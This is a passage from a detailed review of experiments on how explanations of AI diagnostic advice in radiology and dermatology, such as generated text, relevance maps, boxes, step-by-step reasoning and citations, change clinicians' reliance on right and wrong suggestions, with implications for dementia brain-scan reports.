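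The advice was right in 70% of cases in every condition, so each participant saw 14 right and 6 wrong suggestions with each kind of explanation. The researchers chose this rate to get enough errors to study without making the system seem hopeless. Participants made about 1,700 decisions in each condition, roughly 510 of them on wrong advice, compared with 92 in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. They answered only once, after seeing the advice, so the two reliance rates can't be calculated from the data. The condition with advice alone serves as the baseline instead.

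The researchers told participants they were working with four different AI models, so that an opinion formed in one condition would not carry over to the next. In fact, a single classifier produced all the advice. Each X-ray appeared equally often in every condition, and the conditions came in random order. The researchers registered their plan in advance and doubled the payment for the most accurate 20% of participants.

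### Sentences learned from radiology reports

The classifier and the text generator share a convolutional network, which turns the X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid with 1,024 numbers for each square. The classifier predicts a finding from these numbers. The text generator then receives the grid and the predicted finding, and writes an explanation word by word. The relevance maps came from Grad-CAM, a widely used method.

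The generator learned from explanations that radiologists had written in routine reports. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, searched 227,827 reports for sentences that give visual evidence for a finding. Phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for" often mark such sentences. A program identified the findings in each sentence, and 12 rules determined which finding was the evidence and which was the diagnosis. This produced 38,003 explanations, and one of the researchers checked 100 of them and found 92 correct.

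*Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (Kayser, 2025) gives a typical example from these reports: "Right lower lobe opacity is concerning for infection." An opacity is an area whiter than normal lung. Rio-Torto and colleagues note that about 77% of the collected explanations cite lung opacity as evidence. But an opacity can be a sign of pneumonia, fluid in the lung or atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), so a sentence that cites one often fits several diagnoses, just as a small hippocampus fits several kinds of dementia.

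The generator was also trained only on sentences that supported the label they came with. These sentences covered findings that a radiologist had described as present or possible. If the classifier wrongly predicts pneumonia, the generator will therefore tend to write what a radiologist would write about a patient who has it. The sentence may still be cautious, because radiologists often hedge.

A clinician who didn't know who or what had written each explanation gave the radiologists' own sentences an average of only 3.2 out of 5. The generator design that the researchers later used in their experiment scored 2.9. Some of the radiologists' sentences described a change since an earlier scan, which the clinician could not check.

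### Rating the advice and the explanation separately

Three experienced radiologists assessed 160 cases, from which the researchers selected 80. A majority vote decided whether the advice was right. The radiologists also rated the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

An explanation can be rated highly even when the advice is wrong, because when the radiologists thought the advice was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed out image features that would be relevant to the suggested finding. For example, if a patient has atelectasis and the classifier suggests pneumonia, an explanation that describes a real opacity at the base of the left lung is true and relevant to pneumonia, although the diagnosis is wrong.

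The researchers split the explanations into a better-rated half and a worse-rated half, and named each combination of better or worse explanation with right or wrong advice. The table describes their example of each.

| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing: the classifier wrongly suggests atelectasis, and the poor explanations help readers notice the error | Misleading: the classifier wrongly suggests bleeding into the air sacs, and the good explanations lead readers to agree |
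| **Right advice** | Confusing: the classifier correctly suggests aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but the poor explanations make readers less accurate than advice alone | Convincing: the classifier correctly suggests pneumonia, and most readers agree, especially when they see the text |

A good explanation therefore helps when the advice is right and does harm when the advice is wrong, so better explanations do not always lead to better decisions. Readers benefit most from a system whose explanations are good when its advice is right and visibly poor when its advice is wrong.

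The categories depend on the judgement of the radiologists, who agreed only moderately on whether a finding was present, even after the researchers had removed cases that one radiologist rated "definitely present" and another "not present". Kappa values were between 0.45 and 0.50 for each pair (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the advice the study counted as wrong may therefore have been right.

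### How readers responded

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but the table shows differences within some groups of cases. The figures are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for participants' skill and the difficulty of the X-rays.

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Text compared with map | −6.2 |
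| Wrong advice | Text compared with text and map | −7.3 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text compared with map | +6.6 |
| Right advice, poor explanation | Text compared with text and map | +5.7 |
| Quality matches advice | Text and map compared with advice alone | +6.3 |
| Quality matches advice | Text and map compared with text | +7.1 |
| Quality matches advice | Text and map compared with map | +4.5 |

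"Quality matches advice" covers the revealing and convincing cases, in which poor explanations accompany wrong advice and good ones accompany right advice.

The first four rows suggest that text made participants more willing to agree with the advice. That lowered their accuracy when the advice was wrong and raised it when correct advice came with a poor explanation. Several of the volumetric reports had a similar effect, changing how readily readers diagnosed disease more than how well they detected it.

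Participants agreed with the advice 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, and an average of 63.8% of the time in the other conditions. A perfect reader would have agreed in 70% of cases, so the increase is not bad in itself. But some of the extra agreement was harmful, because participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a good text than when they saw no explanation.

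This comparison matters most to a hospital deciding whether to add text to a classifier's output. The losses of 6.2 and 7.3 points are relative to conditions that included a relevance map, so they may partly reflect a benefit of the map. Kayser and colleagues do not report a significant drop for text compared with advice alone across all cases with wrong advice. Their evidence that text is worse than no explanation comes from the misleading cases.

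Text alone did not help even when the quality of the explanation matched the advice. Estimated accuracy in those cases was about 77% with advice alone, 76.5% with text, 79% with a map and 84% with both text and a map. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined information from the text and the map to work out whether the advice was right. When the quality of the explanation did not match the advice, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with the map alone and by 3.9 points with text and map together, although the smaller drop could be due to chance.

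With a more accurate classifier, text would have done better than maps on average. If the overall difference between them was exactly zero, text must have gained about 2.7 points when the advice was right to offset the loss of 6.2 points when it was wrong. If readers behaved the same way with a classifier that was right 90% of the time, text would be 1.8 points ahead.

### How firm the results are

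The researchers made many comparisons, which increases the risk of false positives. When they corrected for this, some effects were no longer significant. The benefit of text and map together in the matching cases remained significant, so it is the best supported of these results.

The misleading cases may have another cause. The researchers measured the quality of each explanation but did not assign it at random. Wrong advice may receive a good explanation mostly when the X-ray resembles the suggested disease, so participants may have agreed because of the image, not the text. The researchers' statistical model reduces this problem by adjusting for how difficult each X-ray was overall.

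The comparison with advice alone has another weakness. That condition had no explanations to rate, so the researchers sorted its X-rays by the average rating of the three kinds of explanation. An X-ray with a good text and a poor map could therefore count as "good" in one condition and "poor" in another. Chanda and colleagues' proposed design, which varies the evidence shown with the advice, would help with both problems.

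### The explanation readers liked best

After the 80 cases, participants ranked what they believed were four different models.

| Condition | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Participants also thought that the model with relevance maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier gave all the advice.

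Participants rated text explanations highest on all five qualities in the survey, including trust and clarity about how the AI had reached its diagnosis. But the experiment did not test whether the evidence given in the text had influenced the classifier, so the high rating for clarity is not evidence that participants understood the classifier.

The clinicians' ratings of individual explanations were more informative, because they rated explanations more useful in the cases they got right, so they had some sense of what was helping them. When they correctly rejected wrong advice, they found relevance maps more useful the less correct the maps were. A map that highlights an irrelevant part of the chest can be a sign that the advice is wrong. The researchers found no such pattern for text, perhaps because text can be fluent even when it is false.

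Participants also took longer when they had text to read. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a case with advice alone, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. They did not spend significantly longer on explanations that contained more errors, so there is no sign that they examined poor explanations more closely.

### Boxes, typical cases and simple trust

A second experiment, published in November 2024 by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues, compared two other kinds of explanation. It included 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-ray cases and could accept, modify or reject the advice of a simulated AI assistant.

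Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the advice. The others saw an X-ray from another patient with a typical case of the suggested diagnosis, along with a statement that the assistant had found the two images similar. The table shows how often the physicians' final diagnosis was right.

| Advice | Box on the image | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
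| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was right. The small difference when the advice was wrong could easily be due to chance, because each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. With either kind of explanation, about three quarters of the diagnoses made after wrong advice were wrong.

Prinster and colleagues also measured what they call simple trust, which is how closely a physician's diagnosis agrees with the advice, divided by the number of seconds the physician spent considering it. If full agreement counts as 100, a physician who accepts the advice after 10 seconds scores 10, and one who accepts it after 40 seconds scores 2.5. Quick rejection gives a large negative score, and a slow decision of either kind gives a score near zero. The researchers interpret a high score as a sign that the physician relied on the advice without verifying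 it.

Physicians showed more simple trust with boxes than with typical cases, whether the advice was right or wrong. A box shows them the right place to look and makes checking quicker, so speed does not prove that they skipped the check. This could explain why they agreed quickly with right advice and why they were more accurate. It explains quick agreement with wrong advice less well, because a successful check would have led them to reject that advice. Boxes may therefore help physicians find an abnormality while making them less critical of the diagnosis attached to it.

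The physicians did not seem to notice this effect. Their confidence in their diagnoses and their ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so a hospital that relied on their feedback would probably have missed the effect.

The study's main gap is that nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether the boxes or typical cases made physicians accept more wrong advice than they otherwise would have. In an earlier study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, doctors in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays more accurately after receiving advice with annotations on the image, and radiologists improved slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. That benefit was for correct advice, so it leaves open what annotations do when the advice is wrong.

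In one of the two 2024 experiments, participants who saw relevance maps rejected more wrong advice than those who saw text. In the other, boxes encouraged physicians to accept wrong advice quickly. The difference may lie in how the researchers made the images. The relevance maps came from a real classifier and were often poor when its advice was wrong, which gave readers a reason to doubt it. Radiologists drew the boxes to imitate a high-performing system, so the boxes probably looked sensible even beside most of the wrong diagnoses. If so, visual explanations help readers reject wrong advice only when the explanations are visibly flawed.

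### Other readers, other tasks and newer models

Kayser and colleagues recruited people who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, because they are likely to benefit most from decision support. The participants ranged from medical students to radiology trainees, and most had studied or worked in Britain or Romania. Specialists might notice more errors. According to Digital Health Insights, trained clinicians in a later dermatology experiment resisted persuasive explanations better than people without medical training. But training does not fully protect readers, since most of the physicians in Prinster and colleagues' study were radiologists. Neurologists in a memory clinic are a mixed case, because they know the patient well but may have less practice reading scans than a radiologist.

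The task was also narrower than clinical work. Participants judged one suggested finding per image, and the researchers told them that it might not be the only or most important one. A radiologist writing a full report might notice an error while examining the rest of the image, or might miss another finding while concentrating on the suggested one, but the experiment could detect neither effect. A yes-or-no question about one finding doesn't test how doctors choose between two dementias with similar atrophy. The session lasted only about an hour, so the experiment can't show whether doctors learn over several months to discount poor explanations.

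The classifier and its text generator are now old. The classifier had an AUC of 0.75, and current systems write much better. Kayser later rebuilt the training data, removing sentences that referred to earlier scans and adding the patient's age, sex and reason for the scan. A clinician checked 100 of the new explanations and found an error in one. Larger language models trained on this data came closer to the radiologists' wording, although the improvement stopped at about 3 billion parameters.

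More accurate explanations will not necessarily solve the problem. If a new generator writes more factually correct explanations whether the advice is right or wrong, it will turn confusing cases into convincing ones when the advice is right, but also revealing cases into misleading ones when the advice is wrong. A template's true sentence about a small hippocampus misleads in the same way when the classifier has wrongly output "Alzheimer's disease". Readers would be better off only if the text became less supportive of the label, or explicitly contradicted it, when the evidence did not fit.

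In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists preferred full written reasoning to a bare list of findings. They mostly agreed that the reasoning saved time, improved their decisions and did not bias them. However, their own first conclusions often matched the AI's, so they had few opportunities to be misled, and their ratings do not establish whether written reasoning misleads clinicians when the AI is wrong.

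## How the format and persuasiveness of the text change decisions

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that radiologists who read a language model's step-by-step reasoning made more accurate diagnoses than those who read a short answer from the same model. This is the strongest evidence that text helps. The study measured decisions rather than preferences, which matters because radiologists can like written reasoning that doesn't improve their diagnoses.

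### One model, three formats

The researchers recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. For each case, they saw a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, then typed a diagnosis in their own words.

Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 24 of the radiologists to work without help. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, which the researchers produced by changing the prompt.

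| Format | Radiologists | Average length | Advice right | Gain in accuracy over no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points |
| List of five diagnoses with reasons | 30 | 209 words | 65% (first diagnosis) or 80% (any of the five) | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain with reasoning was statistically significant. Reasoning also beat the short answer by 7.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true advantage could be negligible or twice as large. This advantage was no longer significant at the 5% level once the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience.

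The short answer in the example that Spitzer and colleagues print contains reasons, although the researchers describe it as a diagnosis without an explanation. The patient is a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that has been blind for years. The short answer lists the main findings and suggests metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The reasoning version names metastatic melanoma of the eye and goes through six groups of evidence. The list puts metastatic carcinoma first and doesn't include melanoma. Because the short answer also gives reasons, the experiment mostly compared long explanations with short ones, whereas Kayser and colleagues compared text with no text.

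In this example, the description of the patient mentions the mass in the eye socket and the masses in the liver. All the evidence in the reasoning comes from that description, so a radiologist could check it without looking at the scan. A sentence about the thickness of the left middle temporal gyrus is much harder to check.

### Did reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's. For the list, it counts only the first diagnosis.

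| Model's diagnosis | Model's explanation | Short answer | List | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about as often with reasoning (30.4%) as with the short answer (30.6%), so reasoning looks good in the last row only when compared with the list. These figures are imprecise because the model's reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only 4 of the 20 cases, giving 92 readings. A real difference of 10 percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected.

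The published percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists gave a right diagnosis after right advice in 320 of 480 readings with the short answer (66.7%) and in 340 of 460 with reasoning (73.9%). This difference accounts for the whole gain of 7.2 points, so right diagnoses after wrong advice must have contributed about equally to accuracy in the two groups.

About 4.4 of the 7.2 points came from the model being right more often when the prompt asked for reasoning. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly instead of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every radiologist in a group saw the same advice, so a single patient could shift the whole group's result. The other 2.8 points came from radiologists following correct advice slightly more often with reasoning (92%) than with the short answer (89%).

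Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the accuracy of the advice. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the short answer. This supports the view that the format itself helps, though it could do so only by making participants more likely to follow right advice. When the researchers looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, reasoning had no significant benefit. They object that this restriction removes the cases in which the model's support made the most difference. But in those cases the formats differed in whether the diagnosis or explanation was right, so including them can't isolate the effect of the format.

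The radiologists also don't seem to have discounted the advice when its reasoning was faulty. They followed correct diagnoses in 94.0% of readings when the reasoning contained errors and in 90.8% when it did not. The format didn't affect how helpful they found the advice either, whereas participants in the chest X-ray experiment clearly preferred text.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups. A radiologist who copied every diagnosis from the reasoning version would have scored 80%. Under these conditions, any text that makes readers more willing to agree will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge the advice.

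The result for the list is more striking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. Length is unlikely to be the cause, because the reasoning was almost as long. However, the first diagnosis on the list was wrong for seven patients, while the diagnosis given with the reasoning was wrong for four, and some of those wrong diagnoses may have been unusually plausible. In three of the seven cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list.

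This matters for dementia because the system built by Zamai and colleagues ranks the same five possibilities for every patient. If a patient has a disease outside those five, such as vascular dementia, the list will still look complete.

### Better arguments for right and wrong answers

Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital examined how the quality of the argument affects readers. In their August 2026 *Radiology* study, 10 readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans, as AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the readers first worked alone and later saw a language model's suggestion with its rationale. They chose from a list of diagnoses. The cases came from a Korean teaching collection, so they were probably harder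 than everyday work.

The researchers deliberately included an AI setup that gave poor advice. GPT-5, given patient information and a radiologist's written description of the images, was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, given the same patient information and the images themselves, was right in 27%. AuntMinnie attributes the higher accuracy to the radiologists' descriptions, but the setups also used different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the descriptions helped.

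The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change.

| Factor | What it affected | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Better rationale | Rejecting a right suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better rationale | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| More expert reader | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
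| More confident reader | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

Suppose readers reject 30% of right suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones, and the rationale then improves by one step on the scale behind these ratios. Readers would now reject about 25% of right suggestions and accept about 42% of wrong ones. Because the second change is larger, the better rationale would help overall only if the model were right more than about 72% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy would be just above that threshold and GPT-4o's far below it. The calculation somewhat overstates the harm, because some readers who accept a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway.

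In one of the study's cases, a 50-year-old woman had a mass in her chest wall that was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lung. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, and its rationale described the position of the mass and how it took up contrast agent. The rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

The other patient was a 61-year-old man with diabetes and mucormycosis, a fungal infection. The model named the infection, citing a specific sign on the CT scan and the rapid growth of cavities in the lung. Three of the five readers were wrong at first, and all five were right after reading the rationale. In both cases the text described image features convincingly, so readers could tell good advice from bad only if they knew which other conditions could look the same.

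Expert readers were better at this. If expertise and rationale quality act independently, one step in expertise would roughly offset one step in rationale quality (1.71 × 0.54 = 0.92). But the study had only 10 readers, so the estimate for expertise depends on a few people. As in the chest X-ray experiment, nobody assigned good and poor rationales at random, so the images may have misled some readers more than the text did.

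The model's confidence seems to have been more useful than its arguments. High confidence was associated with better use of the advice (odds ratio 3.82), although the effect was weaker among experts. A confidence score would also be easy to add to a template like Singh and colleagues'.

In a study of brain MRI published in *Radiology* in May 2026, language model assistance improved accuracy most for inexperienced readers and only marginally for expert neuroradiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*. The model was more accurate when experienced readers supplied its input. Junior doctors might therefore gain the most on average but also face the most risk when the advice is wrong, because they may be the least able to resist a bad argument.

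### Citations that seem to support the answer

Citing sources may also make a language model's text more persuasive. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, which used written questions and no image classifier, physicians resisted wrong advice far less often when they thought a source supported it. The table also shows how apparent support affected their use of correct advice.

| Did a source seem to support the answer? | Corrected a wrong first answer after right advice | Kept a right first answer after wrong advice |
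|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to give weight to the sources. The researchers had three physicians rate the sources for 192 of the questions. The model was right on 93% of the questions where at least two of the three saw support in the sources, and on 66% of the others.

But apparent support seems to have made physicians more likely to switch answers without making them better at judging when to switch. When they saw no support, they switched to right advice in 34% of cases and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 8%, a gap of 26 points. When they saw support, the figures were 77% and 65%, a gap of 12 points. There were few enough cases that the narrowing could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gap widened, as it would have if the sources had improved the physicians' judgement.

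The direction of causation is also uncertain, because Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing might have read an ambiguous passage as support for it. The researchers tried to prevent this by reminding physicians at every rating to judge the source separately from the answer.

Citations could cause the same problem in reports on brain scans. Nguezet and colleagues, for example, prompt their language model to cite sources when it explains a tumour classifier's prediction. Suppose a dementia report says that the hippocampus often shrinks in Alzheimer's disease and cites a guideline. A neurologist who checked the guideline would find the citation accurate even if the patient had frontotemporal dementia and the classifier had misdiagnosed it, because the guideline supports the general statement about Alzheimer's, not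 the patient's diagnosis.

### Comparing these results with the 2024 experiment

The results of Spitzer and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Kayser and colleagues, whose readers agreed more often with wrong advice when it came with text. The experiments differed in several ways.

| | Kayser and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Doctors and students who were not specialist radiologists | Radiologists | Readers with different levels of expertise |
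| Task | Judge one suggested finding on a chest X-ray | Type a diagnosis | Choose a diagnosis from a list |
| Text | A brief statement of the evidence | 63 to 209 words | A rationale for the suggestion |
| Whose output the text explains | A classifier's | The language model's own | The language model's own |
| Advice right | 70% | 65% to 80% | 27% or 76% |

Expertise probably explains part of the difference. Specialists are more likely to know which other diseases produce the same findings, and Song and colleagues found that expert readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

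The readers also had different uses for the text because their tasks differed. When the only question is whether a patient has pneumonia, a sentence about an opacity in the lung may seem to settle it. A radiologist who has to make a diagnosis from scratch gains more from a suggestion, and can check a long explanation against more facts, such as the patient's age, symptoms and other scans. The brief chest X-ray explanations gave readers far fewer chances to notice a contradiction.

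The accuracy of the advice matters less than one might expect. If the advice in the chest X-ray experiment were right 80% of the time instead of 70%, and the estimated effects stayed the same, text would beat relevance maps by only about 1 point, compared with the 7.2 points by which reasoning beat the short answer in the radiologists' experiment.

Both experiments found signs that text made readers more willing to accept right advice, but neither found that text alone helped them reject wrong advice more often than the plainest form of the advice did. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment benefited from this willingness to agree because GPT-4 was more accurate than they were. It could have lowered their accuracy if the system had been less accurate, or if the readers had been better than the system.

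### From self-explanation to a separate classifier

In the experiments by Spitzer, Song and Chanda and their colleagues, a language model explained its own answer. Many brain-scan systems instead use a language model or a template to describe a separate classifier's output, so only some of the results apply to them.

Asking a language model for reasoning can change its answer. More than half of the advantage of reasoning over the short answer came from one extra correct diagnosis by the model, and the rest came from readers accepting correct advice more readily. Text that a program writes after a classifier has finished can't make the classifier more accurate, so at most it could provide the second part of this advantage.

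Template text may also give readers less warning of a wrong diagnosis than GPT-4's explanations did, because a template's sentence can be true even when the diagnosis is wrong. When GPT-4 reached a wrong diagnosis, its explanation was always wrong too, so a careful reader had a chance to find the error.

However, a model's explanation of its own answer is not necessarily faithful. In the example of the woman with the blind eye, GPT-4 named the melanoma first, so the diagnosis was already fixed when it wrote its reasons. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations often don't match how a model reached its decision.

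Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, directly tested written explanations of a separate classifier's predictions. A neural network classified photographs of skin, and a language model, GPT-4V, explained its prediction. The participants included 153 primary care physicians. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the prediction alone or with a relevance map, similar images or text. The physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 cases.

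The physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with the prediction and text, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the text did harm, but it also provides no evidence that the text helped more than the prediction alone.

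Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy and conclude that experienced doctors resist bad advice. In an interview with Zewe for *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the explanation against their training.

The data don't fully support this conclusion. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong one would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the classifier more than the physicians did. This comparison is better evidence that experience protects readers, because both groups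 faced equally difficult cases.

Accuracy could fall further among the 623 people without medical training, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles and were right about 70% of the time on their own. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| What they saw | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction with text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

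Text made these readers follow the classifier more closely whether it was right or wrong. Text still produced the best overall result of the four conditions, because the researchers chose cases so that the classifier was right in 10 out of 12.

The text rarely mentioned signs that were not there. In one case, the classifier labelled a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The asymmetry was real but ambiguous, and GPT-4V presented it as evidence for the label it was given. A language model that explains a dementia classifier could do the same with mild shrinkage of the temporal lobe. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious explanations might have misled fewer people.

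Even doctors may defer more to a classifier when they see its prediction before giving their own answer. Half of the participants answered before they saw the prediction, and the other half saw it from the start. The researchers classed physicians as deferential if they gave right answers only in cases where the classifier was right. Among physicians who received text, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction came first, the largest increase for any kind of explanation. With about 19 physicians in each condition, this is a difference of roughly four people. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

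Text did have one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with it (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI assistance (0.08). When the classifier's prediction was wrong, the match was still better with text than with the other formats. This could matter in a memory clinic, where a neurologist who is rightly unsure can order an amyloid scan before making a diagnosis. The physicians in this experiment saw only a photograph and could not order tests, so it is unknown whether better-matched confidence would have helped them catch more of the classifier's errors.

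## Explanations that a clinician can check against the image

An explanation can expose a wrong output only if the reader checks it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Many people accept the AI's advice without checking if checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves. They check more often when the explanation makes checking much easier, or when a right answer is worth more to them. If this account is correct, designers can reduce overreliance by making errors easier to find.

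### Checking a path through a maze

The group tested the account in five online studies with 731 lay people. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

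The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes, which were 50 squares wide and hard to solve unaided, but had no detectable effect in small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same path but took more effort to follow. In medium and large mazes, people who read the directions accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted path, and the directions worked no better than the suggestion alone.

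In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each right answer.

The time a check takes matters in a clinic, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a classifier is wrong for one patient in ten, and a check reveals half of its errors. A doctor then has to make 1 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 20 checks, on average, to catch one error. That takes a little over three minutes if each check takes ten seconds, but 100 minutes if each takes five minutes. If the classifier is wrong for only one patient in fifty, catching one error takes 100 checks on average. Checks therefore have to become quicker as classifiers improve, or doctors will have good reason to stop making them.

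Mazes are an unusually favourable case because an unbroken path proves that the exit is right. No statement about a single brain region can prove a diagnosis in the same way.

### Three sentences about one brain scan

The table applies the cost-benefit account to three sentences that a program might write beside an output of "Alzheimer's disease".

| Sentence | What a doctor can check on the screen | Cost of the check |
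|---|---|---|
| "The pattern suggests Alzheimer's disease." | Nothing in particular | As much as reading the whole scan unaided |
| "Left hippocampal volume is at the 2nd percentile." | Whether the software's outline follows the edge of the hippocampus | A few seconds, if the outline is on the screen |
| "The classifier relied on this region." | Nothing, because the scan looks the same whether or not the sentence is true | No amount of looking is enough |

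A doctor can quickly test only the sentence about the hippocampus, and only in part. A radiologist can spot a badly drawn outline and judge whether the hippocampus looks small. But the percentile also depends on the comparison group, which isn't visible on the scan, and even a correct percentile is consistent with more than one disease.

A program could make the check more informative by adding regions that help to separate the likely diseases. For example, it might also report the parietal lobes at the 8th percentile for size and the frontal lobes at the 55th. The doctor would have more outlines to inspect, but this pattern would favour Alzheimer's disease over frontotemporal dementia. If the two percentiles were reversed, the doctor would have reason to question the output.

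The claim that the classifier relied on a region is the most misleading of the three, because it seems possible to check against the image. A doctor may see that the region has shrunk and take this as confirmation, but only an experiment on the classifier, such as an erasure test, can test the claim.

Even with explanations, clinicians may also fail to notice when a classifier's reasons are bad. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verification in place of explanation, describes a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI system lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

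The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly separates cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that make it look more authoritative. In an experiment it describes, explanations alone made people accept more of a language model's answers, both right and wrong. Overreliance was lower when sources were cited or when wrong explanations contained visible contradictions. A citation works as a check only if readers can see when it fails to support the answer, as Chanda and colleagues' results also suggest.

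### Comparing the patient with confirmed cases

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a program meant to make a classifier's suggested diagnosis easier to check. It displays the diagnosis next to four X-rays from other patients in whom physicians have confirmed it. The physician can compare these with the new X-ray without knowing how the classifier works.

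The researchers tested the design on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists and the rest from fields such as emergency medicine and surgery. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each kind of help, by choosing from 14 options. The classifier was right on two thirds of the X-rays. The table shows how often the physicians were right.

| Help | X-rays the classifier got right | X-rays the classifier got wrong |
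|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| Suggested diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Suggested diagnosis and relevance map | 65% | 25% |
| Suggested diagnosis and four confirmed cases | 69% | 27% |

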